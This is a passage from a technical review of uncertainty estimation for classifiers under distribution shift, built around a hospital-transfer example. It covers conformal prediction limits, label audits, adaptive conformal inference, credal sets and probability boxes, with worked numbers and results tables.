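In general the excess is u(θ − α)/θ, where θ is the unfamiliar patients' share of the sick in the severe version and α is the permitted miss rate, here 0.1. A larger pool of undiagnosed patients doesn't change the excess, because the argument already allows an unlimited pool. The argument also holds if A's records include patients like the unfamiliar ones, since under joint shift a familiar-looking patient can have a new risk.

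*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) contains a more pessimistic theorem, which requires prediction sets to cover the true label only on average. Without target labels or assumptions about the shift, sets that always meet this requirement are essentially uninformative in the worst case, where every label is equally likely whatever the input. A set's chance of covering the true label is then proportional to its size, so with ten labels, 90% coverage requires an average of nine labels per set.

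Both results concern unrestricted shifts. Assuming covariate shift, label shift or a limit on how far the two populations' densities may differ can each exclude one of the competing targets and make a guarantee possible. But assuming the wrong kind of shift can do harm. Han and colleagues simulated pure label shift with 10 and 60 classes and found that separate source thresholds for each class kept average coverage at 90%, with about 89% in the worst class. On the same data, a correction for covariate shift lowered coverage in the worst class to between 80% and 87%, which was worse than making no correction.

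Some methods do get useful information from unlabelled target data. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives an upper limit on how much coverage can fall, using only target inputs, though the limit may be loose without prior knowledge of the shift. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the classifier's own predictions in place of the missing target labels. Adjusting the threshold then improved coverage but made the prediction sets larger. However, the researchers based the size of that adjustment on the classifier's loss on the target data, which they assumed they knew but which Hospital B would need diagnoses to measure.

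### Covariate shift promises less than it seems to

The argument from two indistinguishable targets predates conformal work on shift. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) used it in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* to study when labelled source data and unlabelled target data are enough to learn an accurate classifier for the target. In one of their examples, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The source data occupy the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target data occupy the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. If the points are close together, the two sets of inputs have almost the same distribution along the line. Covariate shift also holds, because no point occurs in both sets and so none has two different risks. Yet the best simple cut-off for the source data is wrong about nearly every target case.

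A learner can't tell from such data whether the even points have label 1 or label 0. Whatever it predicts, its error rates in those two cases add up to 100%. So for every learner and any amount of data, there is a target on which, with probability at least one half, the learner's error is at least 50%, which is no better than random guessing.

Ben-David and colleagues conclude that similar inputs and the existence of one classifier that is accurate in both places suffice together, and that covariate shift then adds nothing. Covariate shift combined with only one of these conditions does not suffice. Relying on a shared accurate classifier is a problem for hospital B, because whether one exists depends partly on B's diagnoses.

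The same paper examines reweighting, which gives more influence to source cases that resemble target cases. In one constructed task, reweighting cuts the error on the target from 100% to almost zero. A second task gives the learner the same data but flips the target's unseen labels, and reweighting then raises the error from zero to almost 100%.

No real disease alternates between odd and even points, and risk usually changes gradually with age or blood pressure. Assuming gradual change is reasonable, but it goes beyond covariate shift, which only implies that patients with identical inputs have the same risk in both populations. Estimating risk for patients without an exact match therefore depends on the added assumption. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under covariate shift and further strong assumptions, the amount of data required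 grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of the required data can be unlabelled target cases, such as records of undiagnosed patients, which are usually much cheaper to collect.

Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, avoid the most obvious weakness of the odd-and-even example. They assume that covariate shift holds and that any kind of patient who can occur at the target can also occur at the source. Suppose a method guarantees, with 95% confidence, that its sets miss the true outcome for at most 10% of target patients, and that this guarantee holds for every such shift at a fixed sample size. Then almost any given outcome is missing from the sets of at most 15% of patients, which is the 10% error rate plus the 5% chance that the bound fails. For length of hospital stay, the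 sets would have to include a stay of a thousand days for at least 85% of patients. The lemma covers continuous outcomes, and the paper notes a similar result for discrete ones.

This is because a finite sample cannot establish covariate shift when the inputs are continuous. The proof uses a theorem by Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters on the difficulty of testing conditional independence, which here means that the hospital carries no further information about the label once the inputs are known. Roughly, the distant decimal places of a measurement can serve as the odd and even points. Qiu and colleagues therefore settle for a guarantee that becomes exact only as the sample grows. Under covariate shift with overlap, unlimited data would determine the right sets at B, but no finite amount is enough to guarantee them for every possible shift.

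### How many target labels are enough?

A hospital can escape these results by confirming some diagnoses. Han and colleagues give a procedure, which they call a target audit, for turning a modest number of target labels into thresholds. With K classes, a permitted miss rate α and a permitted chance δ that the audit fails, it runs as follows:

1. For each class, collect m labelled target cases and sort the scores that the classifier gives to their true label.
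2. Divide the permitted chance of failure into shares of δ/(2K).
3. If (1 − α)^m is larger than this share, set the threshold to infinity, so that the class goes on every list.
4. Otherwise, find the smallest k for which a binomial count with m trials and success probability 1 − α reaches k with probability at most δ/(2K). Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold.

For 10 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, each share is 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The safest finite threshold is the largest of a class's m scores. It is too low only if all m scores fall below the true 90% point, which has probability 0.9^m. This probability first drops below 0.0025 at m = 57, where it is about 0.00246. A finite threshold in every class therefore needs at least 57 labels per class, or 570 in total. Hospital B has only two classes, so the same formula gives a minimum of 42 sick and 42 healthy patients. If one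 patient in ten is sick, B has to confirm about 420 diagnoses on average to find 42 sick patients.

With the minimum of 57 labels, the thresholds are finite but cautious, as the largest score covers about 98% of the class on average, well above the required 90%. About a thousand labels per class would keep actual coverage between 90% and 95% in all ten classes. In general, estimating every threshold to within ε takes a number of labels per class proportional to log K/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many. Han and colleagues also prove that no method that fixes equal class counts in advance can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

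At 90% coverage, ordinary conformal thresholds set separately for each class need only nine labels per class to be finite. But their guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so a particular hospital's sample may produce a threshold that is too low. The larger audit gives 95% confidence that all the thresholds at that hospital are high enough.

### What happens on real shifts

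The impossibility results describe the worst case, and source data may work well in a particular deployment. Han and colleagues tested this on recordings of human actions, represented as moving skeletons, and on image datasets. They compared one source threshold shared by all classes with a separate one for each class. In the table, arrows go from the result with the shared threshold to the result with separate thresholds. The target is 90% coverage of the true label.

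| Shift | Classes | Average coverage | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, new people | 60 | 88.1% → 88.1% | 69.9% → 77.2% | 3.85 → 4.74 |
| Actions, different dataset and sensor | 5 | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Photographs, added noise | 100 | 83.8% → 82.4% | 38.7% → 66.9% | 2.56 → 3.61 |
| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1% → 97.4% | 19.2% → 86.4% | 1.56 → 3.31 |
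| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2% → 94.5% | 45.6% → 61.7% | 4.88 → 13.93 |

Average coverage was a poor guide to coverage in the worst class. When the classifier moved from clip art to photographs, the shared threshold covered 98.1% of cases overall but only 19.2% in one class. Separate thresholds largely fixed this, but they did not help on the move to a different dataset and sensor, where coverage stayed near 50%. On the move from sketches to photographs, they raised coverage in the worst class but lowered average coverage over the worst tenth of classes from 86.9% to 78.0%, and nearly tripled the size of the sets. The source thresholds did not indicate which outcome to expect.

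A small number of target labels can also be worse than none. On the shift to new people, ordinary class thresholds fitted to 19 target labels per class averaged 75.7% coverage in the worst tenth of classes, compared with 79.3% for source thresholds fitted to about 334 calibration cases per class. Target thresholds reached the same coverage as source thresholds at around 42 labels per class. The audit, which has a stronger guarantee, needed 74 labels per class before all 60 thresholds were finite. Its sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary target thresholds at 79 labels per class, and 2.25 times as large at 149.

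Rare classes further increase the number of labels needed. In a simulation with 345 classes, 91 labels per class were enough for finite thresholds. When the same total of about 31,000 labels arrived at random instead, and the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, 59% of the thresholds were infinite on average. A hospital that wants reliable sets for a rare disease should therefore look for patients who have it, for instance in its pathology reports, rather than rely on a random sample.

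### Using target labels to find the classifier's mistakes

Target labels can also show where the classifier tends to be wrong. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) split the labelled target cases in half. They use one half to train an "audit model" that predicts whether the original classifier is right about a given case. With two classes, the audit model's output gives a new probability for each class. If the classifier predicts "no disease" and the audit model gives a 0.7 chance that this is right, the patient's new probability of disease is 0.3. They use the other half to set a conformal threshold for the new probabilities.

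Average coverage of the true label holds however bad the audit model is, because the calibration cases now come from the target. A good audit model helps the method distribute that coverage better, with longer lists for patients on whom the classifier is unreliable. A variant aims for the same coverage within each group of more or less reliable cases. If the audit model puts patients in the wrong group, a group's guaranteed coverage falls by up to (1 + α) times the misplaced share of all patients, divided by the group's share. For example, with α = 0.1, if a group holds 20% of patients and the audit model misplaces 2% of all patients, the loss can reach 1.1 × 0.02/0.2 = 0.11, which lowers guaranteed coverage from 90% to 79%.

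One of the tests used tissue images from different hospitals, labelled for tumours. The classifier was trained on images from one hospital, and the target mixed 90% of images from that hospital with 10% from another, a milder shift than a complete move to a new hospital. With between 200 and 2,000 labelled target images, every method reached 90% coverage overall. Standard conformal prediction covered too few of the images on which the classifier was unreliable, while retraining the classifier produced needlessly large sets. The audited methods covered more of the unreliable images and kept the sets compact. Zhou and colleagues warn that a good audit model may be hard to train when labels are very scarce, especially because the method has to divide them.

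### Adjusting after every diagnosis

An audit treats hospital B as a fixed population, but patients and practices keep changing. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, assume instead that each true outcome becomes known before the next prediction. Their method adjusts the miss rate that it requests from conformal prediction:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

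Here α is the long-run miss rate the hospital wants, α_t is the rate requested for patient t, err_t is 1 if the set missed that patient's diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. The researchers used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. With these values, a miss lowers the requested rate by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and a success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

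The guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If α_t falls below 0, the set contains every label and can't miss, so α_t rises again. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty and always misses, so α_t falls. It therefore never leaves the interval from −γ to 1 + γ. But α_t is also its starting value plus γ times the sum of all the differences α − err_t, so that sum cannot grow without limit. After T patients:

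|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT)

With α₁ = 0.1 and the step size above, the right side is 181/T. That is 18 percentage points after 1,000 patients and 1.8 after 10,000, so the guarantee is weak early on. A larger step tightens the guarantee but makes the sets swing between too small and too large.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock-market volatility. Over moving windows of 500 trading days, the adaptive sets covered the outcome at a rate as close to 90% as chance alone would allow. Coverage by sets with a fixed requested rate strayed far from 90%, for example on Fannie Mae shares in the 2008 financial crisis. The fixed method clearly failed on the four stocks they display, but the adaptive method did well on all twelve they examined.

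Predictions can be useless even when their long-run average coverage is on target. For example, a rule that lists both possible diagnoses for nine of every ten patients and none for the tenth has exactly 90% coverage. Sanchela and Anand (2026), in *Local Matters*, show that adaptive conformal inference meets the coverage requirement over the whole period but only partly over short stretches, particularly after sudden shifts. Their modification uses recent local errors and corrects more strongly after an abrupt change, and it improved local coverage on nine energy datasets. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) instead changes how the prediction sets are built and keeps the same long-run guarantee.

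Strict control of the average also does harm when nothing is shifting. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, consider methods that keep average coverage within a constant times T^(−β) of its goal on every possible sequence, so a larger β is stricter. For stable data, they add up how far each step's actual chance of coverage is from 90%. The smallest total that any method can guarantee grows like the square root of T for β up to 1/2, which is the rate of ordinary conformal prediction, and like T^β beyond that. The rate changes at 1/2 because the number of misses varies by chance. Even with perfect sets, each with a 10% chance of missing, the number varies by about 30 either way over 10,000 patients. A method that must prevent this variation has to make some sets too large and others too small. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step has β = 1, the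 strictest case. Gui and colleagues construct a method that follows ordinary conformal prediction and intervenes only when the running total of misses is about to break the limit.

At a hospital, getting diagnoses may be the harder problem. If biopsy results take two months, every correction comes two months late. If doctors test only the patients whom the classifier flags, the method never counts the classifier's misses among the other patients, and it may shrink its sets when it should enlarge them.

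### From label sets to ranges of probability

The results so far are about sets of labels, not ranges of probabilities. A patient's true probability stays hidden even after the diagnosis, so the negative results apply more strongly to ranges and the positive results apply less strongly.

Every unfamiliar patient has a disease probability of 0 in the mild version of hospital B and 1 in the severe version. Only the vacuous range, from 0 to 1, contains such a patient's true probability in both versions. A rule for label sets could leave "disease" off 14% of the unfamiliar patients' lists, but a range that must be valid for every patient allows no such exceptions. The two versions have overall disease rates of 8% and 28%, which are the ends of the bound at the start of this section, so nobody can narrow that bound without further assumptions or target labels.

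Labels from deployment can narrow the range quickly. Suppose B confirms the diagnoses of 100 randomly chosen unfamiliar patients and finds that 30 are sick. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the disease rate in that group runs from 0.21 to 0.39. If the rate among familiar patients is still 0.1, the overall rate lies between 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.21 and 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.39, or about 0.12 to 0.16. These labels cut the width from 0.2 to less than 0.04. The same number of labels from familiar patients would not have narrowed the range, though B could have used them to test the assumption that the rate in that group is still 0.1.

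The interval from 0.21 to 0.39 describes the group, so applying it to one patient again requires assuming that similar patients have similar risks. The audit's guarantee for label sets doesn't extend to probability ranges either. The audit relies on a score that can be calculated for each labelled patient, but the equivalent score for a range would depend on the patient's true probability, which is never observed.

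Adaptive conformal inference has a closer counterpart in the work Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra began in 1998 on forecasters who announce a probability, see the outcome and then forecast again. A forecaster who randomises can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses. According to *Efficient Sequential Calibration* (2026), the total calibration error of classical algorithms grows like T^(2/3) over T forecasts. Leaving constants aside, their average error is then about 0.1 after 1,000 forecasts and 0.01 after a million. The paper improves on this rate. *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) develops algorithms that adjust to how much the environment is changing without advance knowledge of it.

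Such a forecaster also nearly satisfies Höltgen's count with extremely narrow ranges, because its forecasts add up to almost the number of events. By that criterion, hospital B would need wide ranges mainly in its early months, before many diagnoses are available. But the totals can match even when the forecasts don't fit individual patients, so a doctor who wants a range for one patient's probability still needs a wider one or further assumptions.

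## How are sets of probabilities built from trained models, and do they widen under shift?

Turning the classifier's single disease probability into a range requires building a set of distributions around it, usually from the trained model and hospital A's records. Those records fit both the mild and the severe version of B, so no such set can have the right width under every shift. It could still widen for patients who look unlike A's, which would warn doctors that the classifier has little evidence there. In tests, sets based on disagreement between models often fail to widen for these patients. Sets based on how familiar a patient looks do widen, but the tests don't establish that they widen by the right amount.

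### Disagreement between models

One approach is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and use the spread of their outputs as the range. If the lowest probability of disease that ten networks give a patient is 0.15 and the highest is 0.3, those are the lower and upper probabilities. The credal wrapper takes the lowest and highest output for each class and keeps every distribution within those bounds. Credal ensembling keeps the weighted averages of the outputs, sometimes after dropping the most unusual outputs. If no outputs are dropped, the two methods give the same range for a single disease, but they can differ for three diagnoses. If one network outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and another (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the credal wrapper's set includes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which is not a weighted average of the two.

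Each network in a credal deep ensemble directly outputs a lower and an upper probability for each class. In the version Hofman and colleagues tested, the upper probabilities are trained on all the training cases, and the lower ones only on the half with the largest errors. Interval neural networks give each weight a lower and an upper value, then calculate the lowest and highest outputs these values allow.

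Credal Bayesian deep learning combines several Bayesian networks, each of which starts with a different prior distribution over its weights and updates it on the training data. The spread comes from the differences between the priors, so its width depends on who picks them. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, used ten bell-shaped priors centred on zero, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 3. Hofman and colleagues drew standard deviations between 0.1 and 2 and also varied the centres. Neither choice was based on evidence about the target, so Carr's objection that somebody has to choose the limits applies here too.

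### Models that fit almost as well as the best one

The spread of an ensemble has no clear meaning, because it depends on how many networks someone trains and how they differ. Relative likelihood provides an explicit rule for which models belong in the set. A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the labels in the training data, and its relative likelihood compares this with the best model:

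Λ(h) = likelihood of model h / likelihood of the best model

The set contains every model h with Λ(h) ≥ α, where α is a threshold between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the miss rate α in conformal prediction). A patient's range runs from the lowest to the highest probability these models give. At α = 1 only the best model remains, and smaller values of α give wider ranges.

A theorem by Samuel Wilks relates α to a confidence level in large samples, under regularity conditions, but the two values differ. For a model with one unknown parameter, α = 0.1 corresponds to about 97% confidence, while α = 0.95, a common setting in the experiments below, corresponds to only about 25%. With more parameters, the same α corresponds to lower confidence, and the theorem's conditions may not hold for deep networks.

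The rule is strict when there are many records. At α = 0.1, a model's total log-likelihood may fall at most 2.3 below the best. With 10,000 patients, that averages 0.00023 per patient, so every model in the set fits A's patients almost equally well. Researchers can't search every possible network, so they approximate the set with an ensemble. They start the networks from deliberately varied points and stop training each one when its relative likelihood reaches a chosen level.

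### Decalibration

Hofman and colleagues avoid training an ensemble. Their method, decalibration, distorts the outputs of one trained network as far as the likelihood threshold allows. It works on the logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each class before converting them into probabilities:

1. Choose a class and add the same constant t to its logit for every training case.
2. Calculate how much the total log-likelihood changes.
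3. Find the smallest and largest t for which the log-likelihood falls by no more than log(1/α). The log-likelihood is a concave function of t, so the acceptable values form an interval, and a simple search finds its ends.
4. For a new patient, add each of these two constants to the logit of the chosen class. The resulting probabilities are the lower and upper probabilities for that class.

With K classes, the method solves 2K small problems once and reuses the resulting constants for every patient. Shifting all the logits together would reach more alternatives, but Hofman and colleagues shift one class at a time because the lower probability could otherwise have several competing solutions. The upper probability would be easy to compute either way. On CIFAR-10, training the single network took about 36 minutes, compared with six hours for an ensemble of ten. The method needs only a network's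 outputs, so Hofman and colleagues could also apply it to large pretrained models such as CLIP, which matches images with text.

The method takes little compute, but it has a serious limitation, which is that the range depends only on the patient's predicted probability. Adding t to the disease logit multiplies the odds of disease by e^t. Suppose A has 10,000 records and the classifier's predictions have an average p(1 − p) of 0.09. At α = 0.1, the two constants are about −0.07 and 0.07. A patient with a predicted probability of 0.2 has odds of 0.25, which become about 0.233 and 0.268, giving a range of 0.19 to 0.21. Every patient with an output of 0.2 gets this range, even if nobody like them has ever visited A. With a million records at A, the range for all these patients would shrink to between 0.199 and 0.201.

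The records that set the limits can also come from outside the training data. Hofman and colleagues had no access to CLIP's training data, so they used labelled images from the task they wanted it to perform. If hospital B had 100 confirmed diagnoses, and the classifier fitted them well, the same calculation would give a range of about 0.11 to 0.34. Under label shift, every patient's correct odds differ from the classifier's by the same factor. Decalibration searches over adjustments of exactly this kind, so B's labels would be especially helpful in that case.

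### Why models can agree and all be wrong

Models trained on A's patients can give similar probabilities for a patient at B even when the training data contain no similar patients. For example, two models might predict disease from a single blood value x, with log-odds of 0.4x and 0.6x. At x = 2, a common value at A, they give probabilities of 0.69 and 0.77. At x = 10, which never occurred at A, they give 0.982 and 0.998. The range is about five times narrower where there are no data, because both models extrapolate towards certainty. An interval neural network whose only weight ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 gives the same two ranges. Yet the true risk at x = 10 could be low, for example if a faulty assay at B produces such values.

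In principle, relative likelihood should avoid this problem. A flexible enough network can change its outputs for unfamiliar patients without changing those for A's patients or lowering its likelihood. A complete set would contain many such networks, so it would be nearly vacuous for unfamiliar patients. But the approximations contain only a few members, often with the same architecture and similar training. Löhr and colleagues argue that the width of these sets therefore depends on the training procedure rather than on the case being classified.

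An example from skin images shows how this could cause harm. Hofman and colleagues applied decalibration to CLIP and to BiomedCLIP, a similar model trained on figures from biomedical papers. BiomedCLIP was more accurate on this collection, at 46% against 25%, but it misclassified a melanoma with high confidence, and decalibration indicated little uncertainty. CLIP classified the same image correctly, with more uncertainty. A doctor who relied on the width of the set would have trusted the wrong model, though one image is little evidence of how often this happens.

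### Counting the evidence near each patient

Löhr and colleagues changed the question from which models explain all the training data to which probabilities explain the data near a particular patient. Their method, local relative likelihood, also starts from one trained network:

1. Run the training cases through the network and store their embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer.
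2. For a new patient, find the 200 stored cases with the most similar embeddings. Give each a weight between 0 and 1, which falls with distance.
3. Add up the weights for each class. Their total, e(x), measures the evidence near the patient, and each class's share of the total is its estimated probability, p̂.
4. Treat the weights as if they were counts of patients, and keep every distribution whose relative likelihood for those counts is at least α.

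The resulting set has a simple form:

KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α) / e(x)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two outcomes it is p̂ log(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂) log((1 − p̂)/(1 − p)), which is zero when p = p̂ and grows as p moves away from p̂. The right side is the largest divergence allowed, and it doubles when the nearby evidence e(x) halves. As e(x) approaches zero, the set expands to include every distribution.

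The table gives the range for two estimates, two amounts of evidence and two values of α:

| Estimate p̂ | Evidence e(x) | Range at α = 0.1 | Range at α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.82 to 0.95 | 0.89 to 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.20 to 1.00 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.12 to 0.29 | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.00 to 0.87 | 0.12 to 0.30 |

Two patients at B with the same estimate of 0.2 can now get very different ranges, which decalibration can't give them. But the range depends as much on the choice of α as on the evidence. At α = 0.95, which Löhr and colleagues used in their detection tests, evidence equivalent to two patients gives nearly the same range as evidence equivalent to a hundred patients gives at α = 0.1.

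The weights also depend on the choice of distance scale. Löhr and colleagues scale distances by the typical distance between neighbouring training cases. A stored case at that distance counts as 0.19 of a patient, and one twice as far away counts as about 0.001, so evidence falls off quickly outside the training data. A wider weighting function would give stored cases more weight for the same patient and narrow the range.

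The method also depends on the quality of the embeddings, a limitation that Löhr and colleagues acknowledge. If the embeddings don't capture the feature that makes B's patients different, B's embeddings will lie close to A's and the ranges for B's patients will be narrow. Löhr and colleagues also leave open whether the sets can have formal guarantees like those of conformal prediction.

Even perfect embeddings would detect only unfamiliar inputs. Under label shift, a patient with common findings has plenty of nearby evidence, even though the correct probability may be 0.36 at B rather than 0.2. With e(x) = 100 and α = 0.1, the range is 0.12 to 0.29, which excludes 0.36. More records from A would narrow the range further around 0.2, the wrong value for B.

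### Tests on corrupted and unfamiliar images

Löhr and colleagues first tested whether their sets grow as images get worse. They trained networks on BloodMNIST, a collection of microscope images of blood cells, and tested them on versions with 11 types of corruption at five levels of severity. They measured a set's size by its average width over the classes. As the corruption became more severe, accuracy fell sharply, and the local sets grew much more than the sets from the other methods, which grew only slightly. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10 with 15 types of corruption.

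This is good evidence that the local sets respond to this artificial kind of covariate shift. It doesn't show that they widened enough, because a wider set can still miss the true distribution. Löhr and colleagues did measure coverage of the true distribution, but on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, with human votes as a substitute for the truth.

A second kind of test shows a network images from a different collection and asks whether its uncertainty is higher on them. The detection score is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. Here are some of the results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on blood cells:

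| Method | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 → house numbers | Blood cells → tissue slides (PathMNIST) | Blood cells → retina images | Blood cells → breast images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.773 | 0.067 | 0.025 |
| Several priors | 0.867 | 0.892 | 0.744 | 0.337 | 0.001 |
| Relative likelihood ensemble | 0.913 | 0.969 | 0.573 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| Decalibration | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.730 | 0.258 | 0.095 |
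| Local relative likelihood | 0.931 | 0.980 | 0.906 | 0.995 | 0.983 |

The local method's advantage over the credal wrapper is small on CIFAR-10 but very large on blood cells. The credal wrapper's score of 0.025 means that it gave a breast image more uncertainty than a blood cell in only about one pair out of forty. Its ten networks were trained on blood cells and no breast images, yet by this measure their predictions varied less on breast images than on blood cells, so a hospital that used the width of such sets as a warning would have flagged the wrong images.

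Making the networks more varied didn't help much. Löhr and colleagues tested an ensemble whose members concentrated on different shares of the training cases, from the hardest half to the full set. On CIFAR-10, its scores were within 0.001 of the credal wrapper's on all four collections in the main comparison. On the breast images, it scored 0.024. Concentrating on A's hardest patients may not prepare a model for patients unlike any at A.

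The local method also needs only one trained network and one extra pass over the training data, so it trained about ten times faster than the ensembles. Storing every training case could become difficult for a large hospital, but replacing 45,000 stored embeddings with 1,000 representative ones left the detection scores on CIFAR-10 largely unchanged.

### What detection scores measure

A high detection score is weak evidence that the ranges are good, because the score depends only on the order of the uncertainties. Dividing every width by 100 would leave a width-based score unchanged. In Hofman and colleagues' decalibration results, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the score was 0.303 at α = 0.4, 0.885 at α = 0.95 and 0.894 at α = 1. At α = 1, the method allows only shifts that fit the training data at least as well as the original network, so the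 sets should have almost no width. Yet these sets had the best scores on all five unfamiliar collections, so choosing α by this test would produce ranges that are nearly single numbers.

How a set's uncertainty is summarised also affects the score. Both research groups mainly used the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and for two outcomes it runs from 0 bits when one is certain to 1 bit when both are equally likely. The probability ranges 0 to 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.6 are equally wide, but their entropy differences are 0.72 and 0.03 bits. Löhr and colleagues therefore repeated their CIFAR-10 tests using width, and the local method again had the highest scores.

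Researchers also dispute whether detecting unfamiliar inputs measures epistemic uncertainty at all. Löhr and colleagues cite Yucen Lily Li and others (2025), who argue that it does not, because a classifier's epistemic uncertainty concerns which label an input should have, while detection concerns where the input came from. A patient from B may be easier to diagnose than one from A. Löhr and colleagues don't claim to settle the dispute, but they reply that their method, unlike an ensemble, explicitly compares each case with the training data.

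Hofman and colleagues had made a similar distinction when defending decalibration. A method that measured how densely training cases surround an image, without producing a credal set, scored 0.973 on house numbers, well above decalibration. They objected that such a method measures how familiar an input is, and that it is unclear how familiarity should affect a decision. Local relative likelihood offers one answer by converting familiarity into a range of probabilities. This assumes that a lack of similar patients at A means a lack of knowledge about the risk, which is reasonable for a hospital with no other evidence. The range would be too wide if doctors knew from elsewhere that the risk is the same for both groups.

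### Probability boxes that widen with distance

Distance from the training data can also widen predictions of numerical outcomes. Chen and Ferson (2026), in *Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation under Limited Data*, use probability boxes, which give a lower and an upper probability that the outcome is at most y, for every value of y. For a patient's length of stay, a probability box might put the probability of leaving within five days between 0.2 and 0.8.

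One method measures each case's distance from the average training case, allowing for the spread of the inputs and the correlations between them. It then compares predictions with known outcomes in a calibration sample and fits a lower and an upper curve that enclose the errors at each distance. The error allowance for a new case is halfway between the curves if its distance is within the range of the training data, and equal to the upper curve if its distance is beyond that range. The resulting set of probabilities includes every distribution whose Wasserstein distance from the original prediction is within the allowance. This is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

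Suppose a model predicts that every length of stay from zero to ten days is equally likely, so the probability of leaving within five days is 0.5. With an allowance of half a day, averaged over all stays, the most efficient way to raise this probability is to shorten stays just above five days to five. This raises it by about 0.32 before the allowance runs out. The reverse change lowers it by the same amount, so the range is about 0.18 to 0.82. With an allowance of 1.25 days or more, the range is vacuous (0 to 1).

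The method's error measure can make the allowance large even for a correct model. Chen and Ferson use the area between the predicted distribution and the observed outcome. When the prediction is a single distribution, this area equals the average distance between the outcome and the model's predicted values. In the example, the area is 2.5 days for a patient who stays five days and 5 days for one who stays ten. Every possible error is above 1.25 days, so the range for the probability of leaving within five days would be vacuous even if the model were right. Starting from a probability box, as Chen and Ferson do in their first example, reduces this effect.

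They tested the method on eight standard datasets, holding out the cases farthest from the centre as shifted data. Its boxes covered 100% of outcomes on every dataset, shifted or not. The next table gives the breadth of the boxes, which is the area between their bounds divided by the width of the central 90% of outcomes in the data. The last column gives coverage for a Bayesian network that averages many predictions into one distribution.

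| Dataset | Breadth, familiar data | Breadth, shifted data | Bayesian network's coverage, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1.45 | 2.30 | 94% |
| Concrete | 2.49 | 13.02 | 99% |
| Energy | 3.32 | 6.41 | 100% |
| Kin8nm | 4.05 | 4.39 | 100% |
| Naval Propulsion | 234.64 | 241.62 | 100% |
| Power Plant | 65.36 | 74.95 | 100% |
| Wine | 3.39 | 8.63 | 100% |
| Yacht | 0.69 | 1.19 | 89% |

Full coverage at these breadths shows very little. Always reporting the central 90% of a dataset's outcomes, whatever the inputs, covers 90% of them with a breadth of 1. Always reporting the range from the smallest to the largest outcome covers all of them, with a breadth only somewhat above 1 unless the data contain extreme values. On shifted data, all eight boxes were broader than 1. The breadths of 13 on Concrete and 242 on Naval Propulsion are far more than full coverage could require, unless a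 few outcomes lie extremely far from the rest.

The Bayesian network also reached full coverage on five of the eight shifted datasets. Chen and Ferson don't report how broad its predictions were, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of their method's advantage on the other three comes from wider predictions. Distance can't explain the result on Naval Propulsion, where the boxes were already 235 times as broad as the central 90% on familiar data and grew by only 3% under shift. But on Concrete, the boxes widened with distance, becoming about five times as broad.

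Chen and Ferson also report a calibration error of 0.00 on all the shifted data. They describe this error as the area between the pooled predictions and perfect calibration, but their formula gives the area between the upper and lower bounds of the pooled predictions. The formula would give very wide boxes a large error, so the zeros fit only the verbal description. Under that description, any box wide enough to include perfect calibration has zero error, even a vacuous one.

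Measuring distance from the average case can also make an unusual patient look familiar. If A treats only children and elderly patients, a 45-year-old is close to the average age but unlike anyone in the records. Local relative likelihood would widen the range for this patient because few recorded cases are similar, provided that the network's embeddings distinguish the age groups.

### Evidential networks

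Evidential networks count nearby evidence too, but they turn it into probabilities differently. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, start from a network that estimates how typical a patient's embedding is of each class. Multiplying this by the number of training cases in the class gives a virtual count n_j, and the predicted probability of class j is:

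p_j = (1 + n_j) / sum of (1 + n_l) over all classes l

They train several such networks from different random starting points and take all weighted averages of the predictions as the credal set. The abstract of the December 2025 version reports state-of-the-art detection of unfamiliar images and prediction regions that "expand reliably under distribution shift". These regions are sets of labels, and the formula shows why they can expand while the range of probabilities shrinks.

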